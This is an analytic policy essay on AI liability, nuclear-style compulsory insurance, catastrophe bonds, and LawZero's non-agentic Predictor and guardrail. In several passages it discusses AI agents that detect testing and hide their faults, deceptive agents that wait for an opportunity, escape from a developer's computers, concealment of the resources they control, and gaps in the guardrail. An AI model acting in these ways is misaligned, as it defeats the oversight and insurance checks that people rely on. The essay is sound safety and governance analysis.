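- A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care is the language of negligence. Victims could lose more than they gained if courts read the override as covering ordinary state tort claims.

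Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills on AI liability, among other subjects, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). They hold 56 seats in the new Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so they would need four Republicans to pass most bills and eleven to override a veto. President Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing" by the industry (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

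### Liability instead of regulation?

By autumn 2026, people who agreed on little else about AI supported liability. Toyo Keizai's *深刻さを増すハッキング…AIの暴走で急浮上するオープンAIやアンソロピックの"法的責任"* lists Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the investor and White House adviser David Sacks, and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Khan wrote that existing law contains no exemption for AI. But some of the new supporters presented lawsuits as a reason not to regulate. In September, Sacks shared an interview in which the investor Joe Lonsdale called for holding AI companies liable and attacked regulation.

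Marcus agreed with Lonsdale about liability but called the choice between liability and regulation a false dichotomy. He argued that commercial aviation has both lawsuits and detailed regulation, and would not be safe without the regulation. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, added that government standards, verification, incident reporting and liability all apply to cars, drugs and financial services. The businessman Mark Cuban replied to Sacks that making companies liable may require new laws for AI, or agreement on how existing laws apply.

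Bengio's claim that liability leaves companies free to choose their methods is probably the best argument Sacks and Lonsdale could use. But he asked for transparency alongside liability in 2024, and for licensing alongside compulsory insurance in 2026. Regulation can also make lawsuits more effective. A victim who has to prove negligence needs to know what the developer tested and which warnings it ignored, and disclosure and record-keeping rules provide that evidence.

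Hawley, who asked in 2023 whether lawsuits might be enough, now supports both liability and regulation. He opposes letting AI companies write the rules or exempting them from antitrust law.

Combining licensing with liability carries a risk that Marcus does not discuss. A company may argue that official approval protects it from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted this argument for medical devices that had passed the government's strictest review, and blocked many state-law claims against their makers. If Congress adopted Bengio's licences without addressing this risk, developers could claim the same protection. A law based on his proposals would therefore have to state that a licence is no defence when a model causes harm.

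## Compulsory insurance on the model of nuclear power

A victim can win in court and still go unpaid if the damages exceed everything the developer owns. On 6 November 2025, Bengio (2025) shared a Financial Times article about his remedy, headlined "Force AI firms to buy nuclear-style insurance". He was more cautious in his own comment, saying that liability insurance could be an excellent market incentive for safety and calling it "an option worth considering". By the time he addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026, he was asking for it outright.

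Bengio didn't expect insurance to be enough by itself. In London on the day of the post, he called state investment in research on AI risks the "most important project for the future of humanity" (Hersey, 2025, *Govt action on AI risks is humanity's most important project, Bengio says*).

### How nuclear operators pay

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, after private insurers had refused to cover nuclear power plants at any price the utilities could pay. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the owner of each site must now buy $500 million of private insurance for harm to the public. The annual premium averaged $1.5 million in 2025.

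If an accident costs more than that, all operators share the excess, whichever of them caused it. They pay nothing into this second layer in advance. After the accident, each owes up to about $158 million per reactor, and a court can add a surcharge of 5%. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers come to

$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.158 billion × 1.05 ≈ $16.3 billion

The law also caps the industry's liability at this total. If damages exceed the cap, Congress has committed to consider whether victims need further relief, but it has not promised an amount.

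After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced evacuated families money for living expenses. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the private cover available at the time. No American accident has yet drawn on the second layer of cover, so it is not known how readily operators would pay for a competitor's accident.

### Five developers instead of 95 reactors

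A July 2026 report by insurers and researchers, some of them from Anthropic and OpenAI, outlined an AI version of this scheme. It would have a private layer of roughly $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The first layer would work much as it does for reactors. The second would be harder to fund with so few companies. If five developers each owed $158 million, they would raise only $790 million. A $20 billion pool would require $4 billion from each, probably just as investors were selling AI shares. If the disaster bankrupted the company that caused it, the other four would owe $5 billion each.

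Such a large bill would at least give developers a reason to watch one another. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) relies on this effect and would make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what one of them can pay. But nuclear operators pay an equal share per reactor, and an equal split among AI developers would charge a laboratory with a non-agentic model as much as one with thousands of autonomous agents. To discourage dangerous agents, the shares would have to reflect each developer's risk.

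CSIS also objects that reactors are at known sites and that a reactor accident happens in one place. A faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, and insurers might argue for years over whether these count as one catastrophe. The drug company Merck spent more than six years dealing with the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack and the resulting court fight with insurers over about $1.4 billion. Such disputes are a good reason to define the triggering event in the law. The objection is weaker in the case Bengio worries about most, where an agent escapes from one developer's computers, provided that investigators can trace the agent.

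### The price of a cap

The liability cap fits Bengio's aims badly. Without a cap, the developer in the earlier example, with $50 billion in assets and a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, faced an expected loss of $50 million. If its liability were capped at a $500 million policy plus a $4 billion share of the pool, its expected cost, including a fair premium for the policy, would fall to $4.5 million. Even with the policy and the whole pool counted together, the industry's expected loss would be only $20.5 million. A rich developer would have less reason to be careful than under ordinary liability, and victims or taxpayers would bear nearly all the risk.

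Congress accepted a cap on nuclear liability because it wanted companies to build reactors. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, recommends a similar scheme for AI partly so that the technology can keep progressing. Bengio wants to slow the most dangerous AI development, so he has little reason to copy a subsidy meant to encourage it.

Some people concerned with AI safety also defend the cap. Cristian Trout, a researcher who now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, has proposed limited liability in exchange for a stricter rule. Under the plan in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), developers alone would pay for catastrophic accidents, and victims would not have to prove fault. This would help victims, who would know whom to sue and could collect sooner,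 but lawmakers could adopt the stricter rule without the cap.

Government cover can also be a subsidy if its price does not depend on safety. Trout (2024) explains in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that American nuclear operators paid the government a fee based on a plant's maximum power output, so running the plant more carefully did not lower the fee. He proposes that AI developers instead pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on experts' estimates of its risk, and that the money help fund safety research.

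The US government has shown little interest in such a role. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told AI companies that "we cannot absolve you of responsibility" (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

### Why an insurer might improve safety

An insurer that must pay for a developer's accidents has good reason to prevent them. It can charge a careless developer more, send inspectors, or refuse cover until the developer fixes a fault. If the law forbids training a frontier model without insurance, refusing cover has the same effect as refusing a licence.

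Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives several precedents for insurers promoting safety. Fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build in brick. After the Second World War, car insurers paid for crashworthiness ratings and lobbied for airbags. Once American states made employers liable for workplace injuries, insurers sent engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945.

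Insurance also makes a developer pay for some of its risk in advance, which is the usual answer to the problem of firms that cannot pay for all the damage they might cause. How well this works depends on the size of the policy relative to the developer's assets. A start-up with $20 million in assets can lose at most $20 million, whatever damage it does. If it has to buy $500 million of cover, its premium will reflect damage far beyond what it could pay itself. A developer with $50 billion could already pay $500 million itself, so its cover would have to exceed $50 billion to have the same effect.

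Trout argues that an insurer can help even when a developer has plenty of money. Developers race one another for customers, and young companies tend to neglect rare disasters. Each developer also underinvests in safety research because its competitors share the benefit. An insurer that covers several developers gains when research makes any of them safer, so it has a stronger reason to fund that research.

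### Why agents are hard to insure

Insurers rely on losses being mostly independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that use AI agents, and each has a 1% chance per year of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, with more than twenty less than once every 500 years. Now suppose all the companies use the same model, and the only risk is a fault that makes every agent fail at once. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. To survive that year, it would need reserves of 100 times the average annual loss.

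Insurers can learn little from past claims about what to charge. CSIS lists losses that range from 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Trout replies that every new technology begins without a claims record. He writes that nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of operating a reactor, which proved roughly right, while the latest government report at the time estimated one per 20,000 years. He adds that testing an AI system for failures is much cheaper than testing a reactor.

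This reply is convincing for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but less so for an agent that can tell when it is being tested, because the agent might hide its faults and so be insured at a low premium. Trout expects AI insurers to face fewer adaptive adversaries than cyber insurers do, except where AI systems scheme against their creators, which includes the danger that led Bengio to propose insurance.

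### The lesson of cyber insurance

Law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that insurance will do little for AI safety because it did little for computer security. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security hoped that insurers would identify the best defences and offer discounts to companies that used them. Instead, they write, most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. Insurers asked about security in long questionnaires but rarely checked the answers in depth. A company might report using encryption without mentioning that it was badly set up. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 then took insurers by surprise.

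Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to rely on similarly crude prices, which would lead developers to conclude that safety work does not save them money. Detailed inspections are expensive, and an insurer trying to win customers in a growing market has reason to skip them. Insurers may also avoid collecting incident details, because victims could use the records in court. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require incident reports, audits and tests without waiting for the insurance market.

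Trout accepts much of this history but points out that cyber insurers have improved, and that some now scan customers' systems continuously and require particular defences. He also argues that even a crude premium does some good if it rises with the scale of a developer's activity, because expanding a risky activity then costs the developer more.

He is right about the incentive, but such a premium is closer to a tax on size than a reward for care. It might slow frontier development in general, which Bengio now wants, but would not encourage a company to replace an autonomous agent with a safer design, since both would cost the same to insure.

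Both sides agree that insurance needs legal support. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, warns that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a developer that will never have to compensate anyone has little to insure. The kind of liability also matters, because if victims have to prove negligence, an insurer may save more by hiring lawyers to hide a mistake than by helping to prevent the next one. Trout therefore favours disclosure rules and liability without fault for catastrophes.

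### Insurers or auditors?

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that insurers would be better judges of safety than auditors whom developers choose and pay. An auditor who is too lenient keeps the customer and may lose nothing when the model fails, while an insurer who is too lenient has to pay the claims. As support, Weil cites Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products and began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned.

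Under Weil's plan, insurance would cover the whole developer rather than a single model, for a year at a time. A new frontier training run, unexpectedly strong capabilities or a decision to publish weights would trigger a reassessment. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, which requires much less knowledge of AI than judging a safety case. Unlike the nuclear scheme, the plan gives developers no immunity from lawsuits.

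Weil admits that his argument fails for the largest disasters. An insurer with $5 billion in capital loses everything whether the damage is $10 billion or $10 trillion, so it has no financial reason to distinguish the two. He wants public oversight of these risks to continue, and he would make insurers disclose their assessments and bear liability for false ones. He also argues that measures such as containment and monitoring reduce both ordinary losses and catastrophes. This is true of many failures, but not of a deceptive agent that waits for a larger opportunity.

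Developers would also choose their insurer under Weil's plan, and insurers could compete by inspecting less, as Schwarcz and Wolff say cyber insurers did. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, would limit this competition by encouraging a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, to cover catastrophic risks at a few major developers. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, suggest that such an insurer could enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research.

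American nuclear operators already insure their own plants through a mutual, whose members have good reason to worry about carelessness at one another's plants. An AI mutual could protect the public in the same way, but it would also let a few large companies set conditions for new competitors. Trout notes that the law would not allow it to exclude companies arbitrarily, but a regulator would still have to check that it did not use its standards and prices to do so.

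### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could provide some of the money that insurers lack by buying catastrophe bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) describes a version in which investors place money in a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays them a yearly return, called a coupon, which is higher if the developer scores poorly on an independent safety index. If a specified disaster occurs, the entity uses the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose it.

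The article estimates the coupon from the share of their money that investors expect to lose each year and a multiple that they demand for bearing the risk:

coupon = expected loss × (1 + risk multiple)

With an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 4 to 6, the coupon is 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million. The 2% is a guess, since nobody knows how often such disasters would happen.

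The seller's bankruptcy cannot stop a catastrophe bond from paying, because the money is already set aside. But $500 million only matches the private cover for one nuclear site. It is also hard to decide when the bond should pay. Waiting for a court judgment is accurate but slow. Payment could instead follow a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, but an agent that concealed what it controlled would not trigger it. AI Frontiers adds that a disaster would probably also lower the price of AI shares, so investors would lose money on the bond and their shares at once and might demand a higher return.

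### Open models, start-ups and universities

Published weights are especially hard to insure because nobody can recall the copies when the policy expires. An insurer would probably charge a great deal for cover that lasted as long as the copies, or refuse to offer it. In practice, the insurer would then decide whether weights could be published, a decision Bengio wants to give to a regulator. The insurer would have no duty to consider the benefits to researchers or poorer countries.

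The cost for small developers depends heavily on the rate. At the average rate for nuclear sites, $500 million of cover costs $1.5 million a year, which a well-funded start-up could afford. At the 10% to 14% assumed for catastrophe bonds, it would cost $50 million to $70 million a year, which few start-ups and no ordinary university laboratory could afford.

The largest companies could avoid the market by setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. Trout warns that smaller competitors would then face exorbitant premiums or get no cover. He would not let a captive satisfy the requirement, because it moves money within one company and provides no independent check on safety.

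Under the nuclear scheme, only power reactors of at least 100 megawatts contribute to the second layer, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Non-profit universities do not have to buy cover for their research reactors, and the government indemnifies them for claims above $250,000. Lawmakers could likewise exempt academic AI research from compulsory insurance or pay for its cover.

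Trout's 2024 proposal for government insurance would make participation compulsory only above a threshold of "effective compute", which is the number of operations multiplied by an estimate of how efficiently the algorithms use them. Such a threshold would account for more efficient training, but it would still gradually extend to smaller developers.

A size threshold can therefore protect most universities and start-ups from the cost, but it also exempts many of the companies least able to pay for an accident. A threshold set at the European level would also exempt the publishers of many strong open models. One compromise would be to require commercial developers below the threshold to carry a small amount of cover, and more if they give an agent dangerous tools or publish a capable model.

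### What insurers would sell in 2026

Insurers were moving to limit their coverage of AI while Bengio was asking governments to rely on them. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that the insurer W.R. Berkley had proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Standard exclusions for generative AI became available to American insurers in January 2026. More than 60 insurance groups had applied to use AI exclusions by September, according to CSIS, and state officials had approved over 80% of these requests. Verisk, which drafts standard policies, was considering further exclusions for AI agents.

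Insurers that can exclude AI losses won't necessarily do so, and many older policies still cover these losses without mentioning them. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that exclusions would be a "backward step". Marsh planned to recommend that clients look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the fears are exaggerated, since existing policies pay some claims and a specialised market may grow as it did for cyberattacks.

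The AI insurance market is still small. Munich Re and AIUC each offer up to $50 million of AI cover per customer. OpenAI reportedly obtained up to $300 million in 2025, less than the private cover for a single nuclear site. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest developers would buy billions of dollars' worth if they could, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

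Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors, and Weil wants Congress to amend it to require insurance too. If Congress required billions in cover immediately, developers could not train frontier models until someone offered to sell them that cover. Congress could instead start with an amount insurers can supply and raise it each year, or adopt Trout's fallback, which would make insurers offer the cover through a joint pool.

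## LawZero and non-profit development of non-agentic AI

Bengio wants governments to fund public non-profit AI laboratories, as well as put pressure on existing frontier AI companies through insurance, licences and liability. The laboratories, which he proposed in December 2023, would be spread across several democracies and work on alignment and on defences against misused or uncontrolled AI systems. If one laboratory's system went rogue, the others could use the information they share to help defend against it. He suggested that their governance include a board with members from civil society, independent academia and other countries.

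In his statement, Bengio gives two connected reasons: the dangers of a single point of failure and of concentrated power. He does not mention the commercial incentive to build agents, which became part of his case later. By June 2025 he was warning that technology firms were putting profit ahead of safety, according to Hemmadi (2025), *Ex-BrainBox AI boss to lead Bengio’s non-profit lab*.

A network of laboratories protects against some failures better than others. Suppose there are five, and each has a 2% chance per year of letting a dangerous model leak. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak per year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%, compared with 2% for a single laboratory. The network is safer only if the other four can contain the damage. They might contain a rogue agent, but they could not recall stolen weights. Sharing information also makes the risks less independent,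 because laboratories that use the same methods may all overlook the same flaw.

### From US$30 million to C$300 million

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with 15 staff and about US$30 million, which he expected to last around 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The organisation grew out of Mila, his research institute in Montreal, which still helps to run it. Bengio is scientific director and shares the presidency with Sam Ramadori, who previously ran a company that makes AI tools for heating and cooling buildings.

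In August 2025, LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation for safety benchmarks and algorithms, which brought its total funding to more than US$35 million. By July 2026 it had about 40 employees. According to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), Ramadori hoped to have 100 within a year and well over 300 eventually.

In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a declaration of intent to cooperate on AI, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. He gave no amount, and LawZero could not yet say how much it was seeking, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that the two governments would provide up to C$300 million. The money would pay for more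 researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computers in Canada, which LawZero will set up with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C.

Canada and Germany have committed up to C$300 million to LawZero. If a Canadian dollar is worth about US$0.72, the full amount is roughly six times what LawZero had raised by August 2025. LawZero did not disclose how the two governments would divide the cost, when they would pay, or what it must achieve to receive the full amount. According to Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, LawZero chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from both market and government pressures. The undisclosed terms matter because a government that can withhold the next payment has considerable influence, even over a non-profit.

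Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, chairs LawZero's board. The board and advisory council include the former prime ministers Jacinda Ardern and Stefan Löfven, the writer Yuval Noah Harari and Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano. The group is international, as Bengio wanted in 2023, but its members do not officially represent other countries, and LawZero is still a single organisation. Both governments presented the investment as a way to strengthen technological sovereignty, which is a different aim from sharing information across a network of democracies.

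### How Scientist AI is meant to work

The core of Scientist AI is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor returns 0.05. A chatbot also calculates probabilities, but of which words will come next.

LawZero wants to train the Predictor on data that separates facts from claims, a step it calls contextualisation. Measurements, proven mathematical results and the outputs of executed code go into the data as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as a statement, along with who made it and where. If a politician writes that a new bridge is safe, the data records as fact only that the politician wrote it, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the bridge is safe. This should allow the Predictor to learn that people lie and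 protect themselves without learning to do the same.

A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for the evidence, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are. Suppose somebody asks whether the bridge will need repairs this year, and the Explainer suggests that its steel has begun to corrode. The Predictor might put the probability of corrosion at 20%, and the probability of repairs at 90% with corrosion and 5% without. The answer is then

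0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22

An engineer who thinks 22% is too low can see which of the three estimates to challenge.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and 14 co-authors, 2026) requires that nothing in the Predictor's training depend on what happens after somebody uses an answer. If developers rewarded the Predictor for being right after release, it could learn to influence events. LawZero's example is a footballer in the Brazilian team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. The requirement, which the paper calls consequence-invariance, rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and choosing between versions of the Predictor by their results after release.

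This restriction gives LawZero a technical reason to be a non-profit. Companies normally keep the version of a product that customers like best. If LawZero did that with the Predictor, it would be selecting for an effect on people, even if its training code made no reference to customers. A company could also follow the restriction, but would lose money by doing so. LawZero faces the same temptation, since it wants to develop products it can sell.

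### The guardrail in numbers

A guardrail is a separate system that checks an agent's proposed action and can block it. In LawZero's design, the Predictor estimates the chance of harm if the action goes ahead and the chance if it does not. The 2026 paper compares the two by their log-odds, and applies the rule to releasing an answer, which is one kind of action. If p₁ is the probability of harm with the action and p₀ the probability without it, the guardrail blocks the action when

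ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] ≥ α

The developer sets the limit α. With α = 1, the guardrail blocks anything that multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more.

Suppose an agent is about to delete some old backups. The Predictor estimates a 0.1% chance of serious data loss if the agent keeps them and a 2% chance if it deletes them. The difference in log-odds is about 3, so the guardrail blocks the deletion. If deleting them raised the risk only to 0.2%, the difference would be about 0.7 and the agent could proceed.

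The rule limits the relative increase in risk, so an action that raises the chance of harm from one in a million to three in a million exceeds the limit of 1, while an action that raises it from 30% to 50% does not. A regulator would probably also want to limit the absolute increase.

Small increases in risk can also add up. Twenty actions that each multiply the odds of harm by 1.25 would all pass the guardrail, but together they would raise a 0.1% risk to about 8%. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit on the total risk of a deployment. However, they assume that a guardrail with a perfect Predictor would stay within that limit, so the developer would have to choose α with long sequences of actions in mind.

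The rule also treats inaction as safe. That is reasonable when the system is deciding whether to answer a question, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records may do more damage than one that finishes. The paper acknowledges that agents would need a safe default action for such cases, and somebody would have to design one for each kind of job.

People must also decide what counts as harm. The authors think a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that theirs need not be perfect, because only the guardrail uses it and nobody trains the Predictor to pursue or avoid the harm. This is convincing when the guardrail checks answers to ordinary questions. But a capable agent trained to complete tasks despite the guardrail would subject the definition to strong optimisation by learning which harmful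 actions it leaves out.

### What LawZero has shown so far

LawZero's main technical result is a proof about how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause too much harm even behind its guardrail. The proof groups all possible Predictors by their training error and gives the bound

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the network's weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share.

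The authors expect R to be tiny because a serious catastrophe would require many mistakes that fit together. Suppose a catastrophe would require a Predictor to underestimate the danger in 40 particular questions, and half of the Predictors with a given training error make each mistake. If the mistakes are independent, R is 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Even if training made dangerous Predictors a million times more common, the chance of getting one would be about one in a million.

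The proof is short and simple if one accepts that C is limited, but it is hard to know how large R and C are. My example generously assumes that the mistakes are independent, when one false belief about a chemical could cause all 40. R is also very hard to measure. Almost no random network predicts as well as a trained one, so researchers can't collect a sample and count the dangerous ones. As for C, the authors argue that training without rewards for consequences should not favour dangerous Predictors. This is plausible, but they have not measured it.

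The result also doesn't cover misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or agents that somebody builds around the Predictor, all of which matter for policy. LawZero's first product is likely to be a guardrail for other companies' agents, so the proof doesn't show that the complete system customers would use is safe.

Of the three works on LawZero's *Research* page in late November 2026, only one is an experiment, and it tests ordinary language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence in a text, either by switching off some of the activity, as developers sometimes do during training, or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion weights, easily identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could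 also learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Without examples, Qwen3-32B distinguished them better when the disturbance was stronger.

The researchers suggest that models might use such signals to recognise that they are in training. If so, a deceptive model would have another way to decide when to behave well. This is evidence for Bengio's view of current AI, but it does not test his non-agentic alternative.

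LawZero has not yet reported results from a trained Predictor. The 2026 paper lists what contextualisation must achieve but offers no finished method, and its claims about accuracy assume ever more data and computing power. Sorting trillions of words into facts and reports would be a large project, and errors could teach the Predictor to treat an opinion as a measurement. LawZero acknowledges that its assumptions would benefit from testing. A fair early test would be to train a Predictor and a conventional model of the same size on the same sources, then compare their accuracy, their tendency to flatter users and the share of dangerous actions they catch.

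### Why the other proposals depend on it

With a useful non-agentic system, society would lose much less by limiting agents, so under the earlier formula B/(B + L) it should accept less risk from them. Suppose agents would bring benefits of B = 100 and a catastrophe would cause losses of L = 9,900. The highest acceptable risk would then be 1%. If non-agentic AI could supply 80 of the 100, blocking agents would mean giving up only 20, and the acceptable risk would fall to about 0.2%. If it could supply only 10, the acceptable risk would be about 0.9%.

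Scientist AI could justify stricter rules on agents by supplying some of their benefits, but nobody yet knows how much it can supply. It would probably do best at forecasting and at choosing between scientific hypotheses. It would help less with the work companies buy agents to do, such as repairing software overnight. A government that banned agents today, expecting Scientist AI to replace them, would take a considerable risk of losing those benefits.

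Using Scientist AI as a guardrail weakens the case for a ban, because there is less reason to forbid agents if it reliably stops them from doing harm. The two governments that fund LawZero have emphasised different uses. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called the design an alternative to potentially uncontrollable agents, whereas Solomon described it in June as a way to oversee the agents that frontier laboratories deploy. Bengio wants both, which makes sense while the research is uncertain. But a law would have to treat the two uses differently, since an alternative to agents could support a ban, while a guardrail could support a requirement that every powerful agent have an independent one.

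### Putting a predictor in a loop

Anyone with access to a good predictor could turn it into an agent. Suppose a programmer wants an online shop to earn $1 million within a year. A short program lists a thousand possible next steps and uses the Predictor to estimate how likely the shop is to reach the target after each. The program takes the step with the highest estimate and repeats the process. The Predictor has no goal, but the whole system is a long-term planner, and it will break into a competitor's database if that step has the highest estimate.

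Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees do not prevent this. They reply that the goal would be written in ordinary program code, which an auditor could read, whereas a conventional agent's goal may be hidden among billions of weights. The auditor could also ask the Predictor what each step would lead to. These are real advantages if the Predictor is honest, but the program would still exploit any loophole in the goal that its author had missed.

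They are also little help if the programmer doesn't want an audit. Somebody with a copy of the weights could leave out the guardrail. LawZero could reduce this risk by keeping the Predictor on its own computers and watching for long series of related questions. The Predictor has no memory between questions, so the surrounding software would have to keep the history. In effect, non-agentic AI would need the same access controls that Bengio proposes for other powerful models.

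A related objection is that the Predictor might contain a hidden planner that gives good answers until a lie becomes useful. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it believes eliciting latent knowledge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains that rewarding true answers may not produce honesty, because a model that honestly reports its best guess can be wrong and lose the reward. Bengio and colleagues think their design solves part of the problem, because the Explainer must state its reasons in words and the Predictor must assign them consistent probabilities. They concede that a model could hold beliefs that never appear in those explanations, and they rely on the bound above to make a dangerous hidden planner unlikely.

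Even honest predictions can change what happens. If the Predictor predicts that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. A prediction that the bank is safe may help it survive, so either prediction could turn out to be accurate. The paper leaves the choice of which one to give to the surrounding software, under rules that auditors can inspect. Those rules would matter a great deal if millions of people used the system, and whoever wrote them would have some power over whether the bank survived.

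### Would anyone choose it over an agent?

In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that systems which only give advice will lose to systems that act, because having a person approve each step is slow and expensive. He also argued that agents can become more intelligent because they learn to choose which data to collect and which calculations are worth doing. If he is right, a system without goals will be less capable as well as less convenient.

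LawZero plans to address the first point by starting with a guardrail that customers can attach to the agents they already use. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that LawZero might work with companies such as the Canadian developer Cohere, and might eventually build a complete alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. LawZero's design partly addresses the second point by letting the Explainer and the surrounding software search for ideas. Nobody has shown that this can match a model trained by reinforcement learning to choose its own next step in reasoning.

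Companies worried about their agents may buy a guardrail, especially if insurers or customers demand one. But every check takes computing power and time, and customers will complain when the guardrail blocks harmless actions. A company with close competitors may choose a weaker guardrail or none. Bengio's proposals on proof of safety and insurance would help LawZero, because a developer could cite a good guardrail as evidence in its safety case or use it to negotiate a lower premium.

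Ramadori said that LawZero would still celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought its product. This is a sensible attitude for a charity, but it leaves open who would pay for the research once the governments' funding ends.

### A small budget and faster competitors

The full C$300 million would be worth about US$216 million at the exchange rate assumed above. If 100 employees cost US$20 million a year for four years, about US$136 million would remain. At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy one training run of roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, with nothing left for failed experiments. Investors valued OpenAI at US$852 billion in March 2026, nearly 4,000 times the full commitment to LawZero. The valuation indicates how much more money OpenAI could raise, though it is not a research budget.

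LawZero does not have to compete across the whole market, and it can test much of its method on smaller models. If the tests succeed, governments or companies could pay for a larger version. The budget is a more serious problem for the guardrail, which Bengio told The Guardian at the launch must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Judging a plan is sometimes easier than inventing one, but finding a hidden flaw in a program may be harder than inserting it. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with the frontier, or persuade a frontier developer to train a Predictor with the developer's own data and computers.

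LawZero's success could also help the companies that Bengio wants to slow down. LawZero expects Scientist AI to speed up scientific discovery, which could include AI research. A Predictor that can forecast which training method will work best would save a developer many expensive experiments. Nvidia, one of LawZero's funders, would sell more chips if a good guardrail made businesses more willing to use agents. Patriquin puts this argument more favourably, citing a RAND report that investment in trust encourages people to adopt AI.

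Bengio replies that safety and scientific progress "can and must advance together". That is persuasive if customers would have used the same agents anyway with less protection, but less so if the guardrail leads them to give agents work they would otherwise have withheld and then misses a rare but catastrophic plan. LawZero could refuse to help with research that makes agents more capable, but answering a general question about mathematics or computer chips may also help that research. In 2023 Bengio himself warned that public laboratories must not start an AI race before researchers had made progress on control.

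### What LawZero publishes

LawZero publishes papers and explains its ideas in articles for general readers, but it has said much less publicly about its plans for code and weights. Its research page describes its findings but gives no rule for what it will release or withhold. In 2025, LawZero said AI should be a "global public good", which could mean open publication or only that everyone should benefit.

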